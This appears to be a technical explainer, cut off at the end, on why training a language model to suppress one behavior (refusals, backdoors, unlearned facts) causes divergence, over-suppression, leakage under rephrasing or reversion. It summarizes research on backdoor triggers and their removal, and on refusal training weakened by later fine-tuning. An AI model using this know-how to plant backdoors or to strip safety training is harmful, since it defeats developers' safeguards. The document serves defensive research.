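# Why it is hard to suppress one narrow behavior in a language model and preserve everything else

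## The task of removing one behavior and leaving the rest unchanged

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers often want to remove a single behavior from a trained model and change nothing else. This target behavior may be answering requests for dangerous instructions, obeying a hidden code word planted in the training data, or reciting facts that a court or a customer wants removed. The usual method is more training, which often works poorly. It can wreck the model or damage abilities that nobody meant to change. The behavior can also still appear when the prompt is worded differently, or return after later training on something else.

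### What training does to a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

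Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If training lowers the first logit to 0, the probabilities become 21%, 58% and 21%. The other two tokens become more likely even though their logits did not change. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that probability removed from an unwanted answer has to go to some other answer, which may be a paraphrase of the unwanted one.

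Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 67% gives a loss of about 0.4, and 9% gives about 2.4. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, which researchers write together as θ. Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and a step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

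θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Shankar and colleagues stress that facts share weights with much else rather than sitting in separate units, so a step that changes one answer can easily change others.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One method that takes less computing power is to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a typical small adapter has about 65,000. Switching the adapter off restores the original model. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) has a chapter on large language models with more background.

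The last tool is a way to measure how far a model's outputs have moved. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The sum runs over all tokens i. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not quite a distance, because swapping P and Q can change the result. In the three-token example, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.43, and that of the old from the new is 0.47. A KL penalty adds such a quantity to the loss to penalize any movement away from the original model's outputs.

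### The common objective

Most attempts to train a behavior away minimize the sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_suppress(θ; forget set) + λ · L_preserve(θ; retain set)

The suppress term, L_suppress, is an average over the forget set, a collection of examples of the target behavior. It falls as that behavior becomes less probable. The preserve term, L_preserve, is an average over the retain set, a collection of examples of what should stay. It rises as the model changes elsewhere. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of preservation relative to suppression. If λ is zero, the objective does not penalize changes to the rest of the model.

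The formula comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge from a model that already has it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) present it in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* as a common formulation, but caution that it may not be the only or the best one. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still describes it as the typical unlearning objective. Notation varies between papers. Shankar and colleagues attach λ to the suppress term, so a larger λ means more forgetting, whereas in Liu and colleagues' version it means more protection.

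A developer can build the suppress term in two ways. The first, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the cross-entropy loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable. It does not specify what the model should output instead. The second uses ordinary cross-entropy to train the model toward a replacement answer, such as a refusal or "I don't know". Liu and colleagues describe a project that tried to make a model forget Harry Potter and used "Skyball" as the replacement for "Quidditch".

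The preserve term also comes in two main forms. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses cross-entropy on the retain set, which keeps training the model on the answers written there. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's, whether or not those were correct. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared six unlearning methods and found that those that learn the retain set's answers did more damage than those that match the original model's outputs.

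Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, write out a single step of the procedure. The program draws a small batch from each set, computes one gradient for the suppress term and one for the preserve term, combines them, and moves the weights. In the simplest version the combination is a weighted sum:

θ ← θ − η (g_suppress + λ · g_preserve)

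Both gradients act on the same weights, and nothing in the sum stops them from pulling in opposite directions.

### Four cases of the same problem

Researchers on refusals, backdoors, unlearning and fine-tuning mostly publish separately, but their problems have the same structure.

| Case | What training changes | What stands for "everything else" | What the developer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
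| Refusal training | Harmful requests get a refusal instead of an answer | Ordinary requests, with the original model's answers | The full range of harmful requests |
| Backdoor removal | Prompts that contain the trigger get the answer they would get without it | Ordinary text or prompts without the trigger | Often, the trigger itself |
| Unlearning | The model stops giving out specified facts or texts | Questions or texts on other subjects | The other phrasings that bring a fact out |
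| Narrow fine-tuning | The model takes on a new skill or habit in one domain | The original model's output probabilities | How far the lesson will generalize |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give an example that closely fits the objective. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model that already refused most harmful requests, and trained it further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, which they called a "utility anchor". The refusals had a weight of 0.2 and the anchor 0.8, which amounts to a λ of 4. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the 256 requests had to represent every harmful request a user might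 make.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines the goal of removal precisely. If x is an ordinary prompt and τ(x) is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, the repaired model should give both prompts the same probabilities over answers that the backdoored model gives x. The paper reports that existing methods also change the model's outputs on harmless prompts.

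Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has already found the trigger, but Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that defenders typically have not. The forget set is easy to write when the trigger is known. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues inserted the trigger into about 1% of a body of ordinary text and left the ordinary continuation in place, and the model learned to ignore the trigger within twenty training steps. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors intact. In these experiments, then, training on good examples alone did not replace the suppress term, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot write that term directly.

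In unlearning, the ideal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, the texts it is meant to forget. Retraining from scratch without those texts would achieve this by definition, but it is far too expensive for a large model. Liu and colleagues point out that the forget set need not come from the original training data. Developers may write it themselves to represent a whole subject, in which case unlearning must also cover similar material outside the set. Liu and colleagues also criticize earlier work, with some justification, for often leaving the line between what to forget and what to keep undefined.

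Narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one small domain, fits the formula more loosely. The first term adds a behavior instead of suppressing one, but the goal is still to leave everything else unchanged. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) add a KL penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples. Instead of using a separate retain set, they compute the penalty on the fine-tuning examples themselves, running each one a second time with the LoRA adapter switched off. The penalty prevents emergent misalignment well, but it also hinders wanted learning, and it performed poorly on a made-up arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's.

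It is hard to predict how far the effects of narrow training will spread, because small properties of the data can matter. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in response length.

### A small target and a vast remainder

A developer can list the facts to remove, or at least collect a fair sample of the unwanted behavior, but can't list everything else the model does. Peleg and colleagues call this an "asymmetric generalization problem" because the forget set is finite, whereas what should stay includes every fact and skill outside it. A retain set of a few hundred or a few thousand examples has to represent all of that. The preserve term in the objective measures change only on those examples, so other facts and skills are preserved only if the protection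 happens to generalize to them.

In one test, they trained a small model to forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using a retain set that never contained the word "Challenger". Then they asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but after training with five of the six methods, the model gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The question has nothing to do with the disaster, but during this training the word had appeared only in examples of what to forget.

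Even a small target is hard to suppress completely, because people can ask about 25 facts in any number of ways. Suppression therefore has to generalize from the training examples to every form of the target without affecting anything else. In refusal training, the target itself is open-ended and is small only compared with the rest of what a model can do.

### Four kinds of failure

Training can diverge, meaning that the loss or the weights grow out of control and the model stops working. Gradient ascent is prone to this because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximizing it has no natural stopping point. Xiao and colleagues used gradient ascent alone to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. Its score on a test of that knowledge fell from 64.4% to 24.7%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 59.8% to 24.7%, where guessing gives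 25%. Adding a cross-entropy preserve term raised the MMLU score only to 25.1%, though in a parallel task on cybersecurity it raised the MMLU score from 26.6% to 55.6%.

Over-suppression is less dramatic because the model still works, but it has lost things it should have kept. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports results for negative preference optimization, a suppress term with a built-in limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta model, it lowered scores by 22.9 points on the forget set and 15.8 points on the retain set. A method with a KL penalty did not measurably lower retain-set scores, but it lowered forget-set scores by only 2 points.

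Under-suppression is the opposite error, in which the target behavior survives in forms that training did not cover. Peleg and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. With one well-known method, RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, but 100% when they reversed the questions by giving the detail and asking for the event. Testing only direct questions would have made the forgetting look almost complete.

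When developers suppress a behavior, they often trade one error for another. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) explains that a weak procedure may leave the model able to reproduce the target content, while an aggressive one may damage unrelated abilities. Raising λ or lowering the learning rate usually reduces one of these errors but worsens the other.

Reversion is the return of a suppressed behavior after further training, and it can happen even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless set of dialogue summaries, and its harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Later training can also remove an unwanted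 behavior. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed backdoored models through ordinary fine-tuning and found outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence.

Two words for these problems, "unstable" and "brittle", are easy to confuse. "Unstable" describes a training run that diverges, or whose outcome swings with small changes in settings such as the learning rate, a sensitivity that Liu and colleagues note in gradient ascent. "Brittle" describes a finished model in which the behavior is gone in the developer's tests but reappears under a new phrasing (under-suppression) or after more training (reversion). Over-suppression is neither, because a model can lose half of its chemistry knowledge in a smooth training run and never regain it.

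## Why pushing down an output's probability is unstable

When ordinary training raises an output's probability, its steps shrink as the probability nears 1, so the run settles. Gradient ascent, the simplest suppress term, reverses the direction of training, and its steps grow as the probability falls and stay large even after the probability is negligible.

### The gradient of a softmax output

Write z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the token in the training text. The cross-entropy loss on that token is

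L = −log p_y = log(Σ e^(z_j)) − z_y

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Differentiating the first part with respect to a logit z_i gives p_i. Differentiating the second part gives −1 if i is y and 0 otherwise. The whole gradient is therefore

∂L/∂z = p − e_y

where e_y is a one-hot vector, a list with 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. The entry for y is p_y − 1, and every other entry is simply that token's probability. Ignoring signs, the entries add up to 2(1 − p_y). This total vanishes as p_y approaches 1 and reaches its maximum of 2 as p_y approaches 0.

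Gradient descent subtracts this vector from the logits, and gradient ascent adds it. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Paris" (70%), "London" (20%) or "Rome" (10%), and a developer wants to suppress "Paris". The gradient is (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1). An ascent step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the logits, lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.3 and raises the other two by 0.2 and 0.1. Repeating the step gives this sequence:

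| Steps taken | Paris | London | Rome | Next change in the logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | −0.30 |
| 1 | 59% | 28% | 13% | −0.41 |
| 2 | 44% | 41% | 16% | −0.56 |
| 3 | 24% | 59% | 18% | −0.76 |
| 4 | 8% | 77% | 15% | −0.92 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 89% | 10% | −0.98 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 95% | 5% | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.1% | −1.00 |

After six steps, "Paris" has almost no probability left, but the steps have reached full size. From then on, each step lowers the logit of "Paris" by about 1, raises the logit of "London" by about 1, and adds about 2 to the loss. Ten steps of ordinary descent from the same start would raise the probability of "Paris" to 94%, and the change in its logit per step would shrink from 0.30 to 0.06.

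Ascent also overshoots the goal of unlearning. A model that had never seen the forget set might still give "Paris" a probability of, say, 20%. The run in the table passes that value during the fourth step, while the steps are still growing. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in language models, where ascent may first bring a model closer to one retrained without the forget set but then moves it far away. Shankar and colleagues likewise conclude that ascent starts a new path rather than retracing the original training.

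Developers can stop gradient ascent early, but it is hard to know when. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, results were best at the sixth gradient step and then got much worse. The best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

### From growing logits to growing weights

In a real model, training changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) works out what ascent does to the weights of a plain feedforward network, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and passes the result on.

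Their argument starts from the largest gap m between the logit of any other token and the logit of y. With K tokens, the loss lies between two limits:

m ≤ L ≤ log(1 + K e^m)

The loss can therefore grow without limit only if m does, which requires at least one logit to grow without limit. The final layer computes the logits as z = W a, where a is the layer's input and W is its weight matrix. If a stays bounded, W must grow without limit. If a does not stay bounded, the gradient for W must become arbitrarily large at some steps, because its size is the size of p − e_y times the size of a, and the size of p − e_y does not shrink. A further theorem shows that, under extra conditions, the gradients of earlier layers also grow, because the gradient for an early layer is multiplied by the weights of the later ones.

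These theorems assume that the loss goes to infinity and do not prove that a given training run will get there. They cover only pure ascent, without a preserve term, and do not give the speed of the growth. In the "Paris" example the logits drift at a constant speed, but a product of weights can grow much faster. Suppose a logit equals −ab for two weights a and b, and ascent pushes the logit down with constant force. The push on a is then proportional to b, and the push on b is proportional to a, so both weights grow exponentially. A LoRA adapter has a similar form, because it is the product of two thin matrices, A and Bᵀ.

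Garg and colleagues measured this growth in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, while training it to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. They combined ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, but the descent did not prevent the growth. Over 1,000 steps with a standard LoRA adapter, the gradients in the feedforward layers reached a size of about 100,000, and the norms of those layers grew to as much as 280 times their initial values. The attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, grew much less.

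*Stable Forgetting* addresses the instability by limiting the adapter, without changing the loss. Standard LoRA adds the matrix ABᵀ to the weights. The bounded version instead adds φ(ABᵀ), where φ is applied to each entry separately and is either the hyperbolic tangent or a sine, sin(100x). Both functions stay between −1 and 1, so the addition to the weights cannot grow without limit even if A and B do.

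With the sine, gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. With the hyperbolic tangent, they levelled off between 1,000 and 10,000, and with ReLU, which has no upper limit, they were the most erratic. The comparison supports using a bounded function. It also suggests that the bound is only part of the explanation, because the sine and the hyperbolic tangent have the same limits but produced gradients of very different sizes.

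The paper's evidence on forgetting is weaker than its evidence on stability. The headline TOFU score is 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five repeated runs averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.021. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the text gives scores of 0.85 to 0.92, but the accompanying table lists 0.42 to 0.48.

### A loss that fades as the answer becomes unlikely

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss instead. It derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one wanted (y₊) and one unwanted (y₋). For each answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The DPO loss for a pair is

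L_DPO = −log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Zhang and colleagues drop the wanted answer and keep the unwanted one. Up to a constant factor, this leaves

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set. At the start r is 1. As r approaches zero the loss approaches zero, so it has a floor, whereas the loss in gradient ascent falls forever.

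The gradient shows what the floor does. Differentiating log(1 + r^β) gives β r^β / (1 + r^β) times the derivative of log r. Since the original model does not change, log r has the same derivative as the log-probability of the answer, log π. The result is

∇L_NPO = W ∇log π, with W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Plain gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, but with W fixed at 1. NPO therefore starts out identical to gradient ascent, but W then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, W is 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and 0.02 when it has a hundredth. W shrinks more slowly when β is smaller. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at a hundredth of the original probability and falls to 0.18 only at one ten-billionth. A long answer can reach that point quickly, since each token in a 50-token answer need only fall to 63% of its original probability. As β approaches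 zero, W approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Let s = −log r measure how far the answer's probability has fallen. Under ascent, s grows at a roughly constant rate, so it is roughly proportional to the number of steps t. Under NPO, the rate is proportional to W, which is close to 2e^(−βs) once r is small, so s grows only as (1/β) log t. Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for logistic regression, a very simple classifier, where the distance of the weights from their starting values grows linearly under ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps multiplies that distance by 100 under ascent and roughly doubles it under NPO.

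The proof assumes that the examples in the forget set are nearly unrelated and that training uses plain gradient descent. The experiments on language models used AdamW, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so a uniformly smaller gradient does not necessarily mean a smaller step. The theorem therefore can't explain all of NPO's stability in practice. On TOFU, NPO's forgetting scores did level off after several passes over the data instead of collapsing. But NPO only slows the drift, and, like gradient ascent, it does not specify what the model should answer instead.

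### Bounded losses with a replacement answer

Training toward a replacement such as "No idea" solves both problems. The cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the replacement becomes likely. But a model that knows the answer initially gives "No idea" almost no probability, so the gradient starts near its maximum of 2. If the preserve term measures distance from the original model, it doesn't counteract the first step, because the two models are still identical and the term's gradient is zero.

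Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, replace cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compare two sets of probabilities P and Q, it first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then averages the KL divergences of P and Q from M:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The result never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The method, called JensUn, uses this divergence both to pull answers on the forget set toward repeated copies of "No idea" and to keep answers on the retain set close to the original model's.

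Let q be the probability of the next token of the replacement. The total size of the gradient with respect to the logits is 2(1 − q) for cross-entropy and

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At q = 0.001 the two sizes are 2.00 and 0.007, at q = 0.3 they are 1.40 and 0.31, and at q = 0.9 they are 0.20 and 0.07. The Jensen–Shannon push thus begins gently, is strongest when the replacement has about a third of the probability, and fades again. The formula also implies a slow start, since a replacement with almost no probability produces almost no gradient.

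When Singh and colleagues used KL divergence, the forget set produced large gradients at first, and the quality of the model's general answers dropped early and did not recover. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, which JensUn uses, the gradients from the forget and retain sets stayed close in size. On Llama-3.2-3B, both versions removed nearly all the chosen facts, but a judge model gave the KL version a win rate of 0.36 against the original model and JensUn 0.48, where 0.5 means equal quality. Both versions train toward a replacement answer, so the choice of answer alone cannot explain the gap. The gap is consistent with the large early gradients damaging the KL version. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

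### Where the lost probability goes

In the table above, "Rome" first rose from 10% to 18% and then fell to 0.1%, although training never targeted it. Almost all the probability ended up on "London", the most likely alternative at the start. This happens because gradient ascent raises the logit of every token except the suppressed one in proportion to that token's probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, and its lead grows with every step.

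The effect is stronger when the unwanted token is already unlikely. Suppose the developer starts again with "Paris" at 70%, "London" at 20% and "Rome" at 10%, but suppresses "Rome". One step changes the logits by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, and the probabilities become 83%, 14% and 2%. "London" falls from 20% to 14% even though the step raised its logit, because the logit of "Paris" rose much more.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier in which only the final layer changes, the paper proves that a gradient ascent step on the unwanted output's loss always lowers that output's probability and always raises the probability of the likeliest other output. The effect on the rest depends on the starting probabilities. If all outputs start equally likely, the others rise equally. If one output dominates, as is common in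 a trained language model, nearly all the others fall. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the effect, lists machine unlearning among the settings where such negative gradients occur. Unlearning by gradient ascent is especially prone to the effect because it keeps lowering the probability of the forget set after it has become unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real language models, training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO. As training went on, the wanted answers, the unwanted answers and paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find out where the lost probability went, they tracked the sequence formed by the model's most probable token at each position. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, faster than the answers used in ordinary fine-tuning rose during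 that training. The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training.

Their counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the wanted and the unwanted answers before DPO, so that the unwanted ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. This slowed the loss of probability from other outputs. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This remedy would be an odd way to unlearn dangerous knowledge, because it starts by training the model on the material the developer wants to remove.

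*SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, and from preference training to reinforcement learning, where a program samples answers and lowers the probability of those that score badly. Penalizing answers that were already improbable makes the model's outputs less varied, so it explores fewer ways to solve a problem.

### When wanted answers lose probability too

DPO includes a wanted answer, but that doesn't determine where the probability goes. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the wanted and unwanted answers, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) emphasizes. If the wanted answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −120 while the unwanted answer's falls from −110 to −150, the gap widens from 10 to 30, so the loss improves even though the wanted answer is now far less likely.

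In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of the wanted answer. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Several versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that became more likely.

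Softmax can produce this result only when the logits are linked, as they are in a language model. The network summarizes the prompt in one list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each token has its own vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two, so any change to the hidden vector moves many logits at once. If training could set each logit separately, the DPO gradient for two one-word answers would raise the wanted logit, lower the unwanted one and leave the rest alone, so the wanted answer would always gain probability.

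Suppose the vectors for three words differ mainly along one direction, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at +1 and "Never" at +2. To favor "No" over "Never", training must move the hidden vector in the negative direction. Moving it by one unit lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become 51%, 2% and 47%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has increased, but the model now answers "Yes" nearly half the time.

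Razin and colleagues prove the general case. For one-word answers, the wanted token loses more probability the larger this sum is:

W₊ · W₋ + Σ p_j W_j · (W₊ − W₋)

W₊, W₋ and W_j are the vectors of the wanted token, the unwanted token and any other token j, and the sum runs over those other tokens. The first part is large when the wanted and unwanted tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when the vectors of other tokens with high probability point in the direction that training moves the hidden vector.

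For longer answers, the similarity score is S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|², where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors at every position of the wanted and unwanted answers. In tests on three models, training on groups of pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the wanted answers more, while training on groups with low scores raised it. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the losses.

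The same mechanism can undo refusal training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts more often. They sampled two answers from the model for each prompt and marked refusals as preferable. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training pushed one refusal down in favor of another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller Google model, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain these drops.

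Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a cross-entropy term on the wanted answers also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely stops the probability of wanted answers from falling in its DPO runs, but it did not test the same setup without the term.

Displacement can be harmless, since the probability may go to an equally good answer. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, so the probability may be more likely to go to a wrong one. This may be why several studies cited in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) found that DPO tends to reduce scores on mathematics and reasoning.

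Once displacement begins, it rarely reverses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual wanted answers through four passes over the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Under an alternative loss called SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. SquaredPO pulls the model back toward the original more strongly as a wanted answer loses more probability.

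## How the suppress and preserve terms interfere

A bounded loss keeps the suppress term from diverging, but that term can still conflict with an added preserve term. Whether a single training step can improve both depends on the directions of their gradients.

### When one step can serve both terms

Write g_s for the gradient of the suppress term and g_p for the gradient of the preserve term. A small step against g_s changes the preserve loss by about

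−η g_s · g_p

where the inner product g_s · g_p multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and suppressing the target behavior raises the preserve loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_s = (3, 1) and g_p = (−1, 1). The inner product is −3 + 1 = −2. The table shows the first-order effect of one step against g_s + λg_p with a learning rate of 0.1:

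| λ | Combined gradient | Change in suppress loss | Change in preserve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | (−2, 6) | 0 | −0.8 |
| 8 | (−5, 9) | +0.6 | −1.4 |

Only values of λ between 1 and 5 lower both losses. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the useful range runs from |g_s · g_p| / |g_p|² to |g_s|² / |g_s · g_p|. It narrows as the gradients approach opposite directions and disappears when they are exactly opposed.

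The range also shifts during training, while λ usually stays fixed. Peleg and colleagues point out that the suppress term dominates early but later fades, after which the preserve term dominates. A λ that suits the start of a run can therefore be wrong for the end.

Conflict also tends to grow during training. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the cosine similarity of the two gradients (their inner product divided by both lengths) while a model unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the similarity dropped sharply as the loss on the retain set rose.

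### How sensitive the result is to λ

Peleg and colleagues varied the weight of the preserve term while training Llama-3.2-3B to forget its 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. They kept the learning rate fixed and used GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with cross-entropy on the retain set. A fact counts as known if the model states it in answer to at least one test question. The retain score is the percentage of questions about other things that the model answers correctly.

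| Weight of the preserve term | Target facts still known | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 46.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 41.4 |
| 2 | 4% | 45.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 47.4 |

Raising the weight on the preserve term from 1 to 5 protects more and suppresses less, as expected. Suppression fails quickly, with one fact still known at a weight of 2 and 15 at a weight of 5. But halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 left 17 facts known and raised the retain score, which a simple trade-off between the two terms can't explain.

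The sweep has only one run per setting, so chance may play a part, but the same oddity appeared in Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model. There, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of known facts from 8% to 48% and the retain score from 42.3 to 46.0. With a weight of 1, cutting Llama's learning rate by 40% also raised the share of known facts, from 0% to 40%. MMLU scores stayed between 56.6% and 57.9% throughout the sweep in the table, so a general knowledge test would have barely shown these differences.

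A bounded loss can make the preserve weight easier to choose, but a range that is safe on one model may not be safe on another. With JensUn, preserve weights from 0.25 to 2 left Llama with at most one known fact and a retain score close to 49 or 50. On Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 raised the share of known facts from 0% to 88% and lowered the retain score from 50.2 to 46.6.

### Coherence between the forget and retain data

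The inner product describes one step. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study many steps using linear stability analysis, which approximates training near a minimum of the loss with a linear rule. Near the minimum, the gradient for each example is roughly its curvature matrix times the distance from the minimum. Curvature is how fast a loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. The rule weights descent on the retain set by 1 − α and ascent on the forget set by α.

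Suppose α = 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the forget and retain losses both have a curvature of 10 along a single direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.1 × (7 − 3) = 0.6, so the weights return to where they started and nothing is forgotten. If the retain loss is flat in that direction, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the weights move away from the minimum.

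Coherence measures how far the examples share directions of curvature. For every pair of one forget example and one retain example, Chang and Khanna take a weighted average of the two curvature matrices, D_i. They compare each average with every other through

S_ij = ‖D_i^½ D_j^½‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Coherence is then

σ = (largest eigenvalue of S) / (largest eigenvalue of any D_i)

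An eigenvalue measures how much a matrix stretches one of its eigenvectors. σ is large when the pairs curve in the same directions and small when they curve in unrelated directions.

Chang and Khanna prove that the weights leave the minimum if the largest eigenvalue of the average of all the D_i exceeds a threshold proportional to σ. High coherence raises the threshold because ascent on one set and descent on the other largely cancel, so unlearning stalls. Low coherence, a higher learning rate or smaller batches make escape easier. Chang and Khanna call this escape "divergence" and count it as successful forgetting. The linear rule cannot distinguish successful forgetting from a training run breaking down, because it does not determine where the weights end up or what the model can still do there.

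Memorized examples should therefore be easier to forget than examples that share a strong common pattern. Chang and Khanna tested this on an image classifier by adding noise to its training images, which forced it to memorize more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although the runs varied widely.

Chang and Khanna did not test their theory on language models, and it may not apply to them. It assumes that the gradient of every training example is zero at the start, which is more realistic for a small network that fits its data perfectly than for a large language model. They also expect ascent without a preserve term to stagnate, but in the language model that Xiao and colleagues trained, it reduced performance on general knowledge to the level of guessing.

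### Directions in which the gradients cancel

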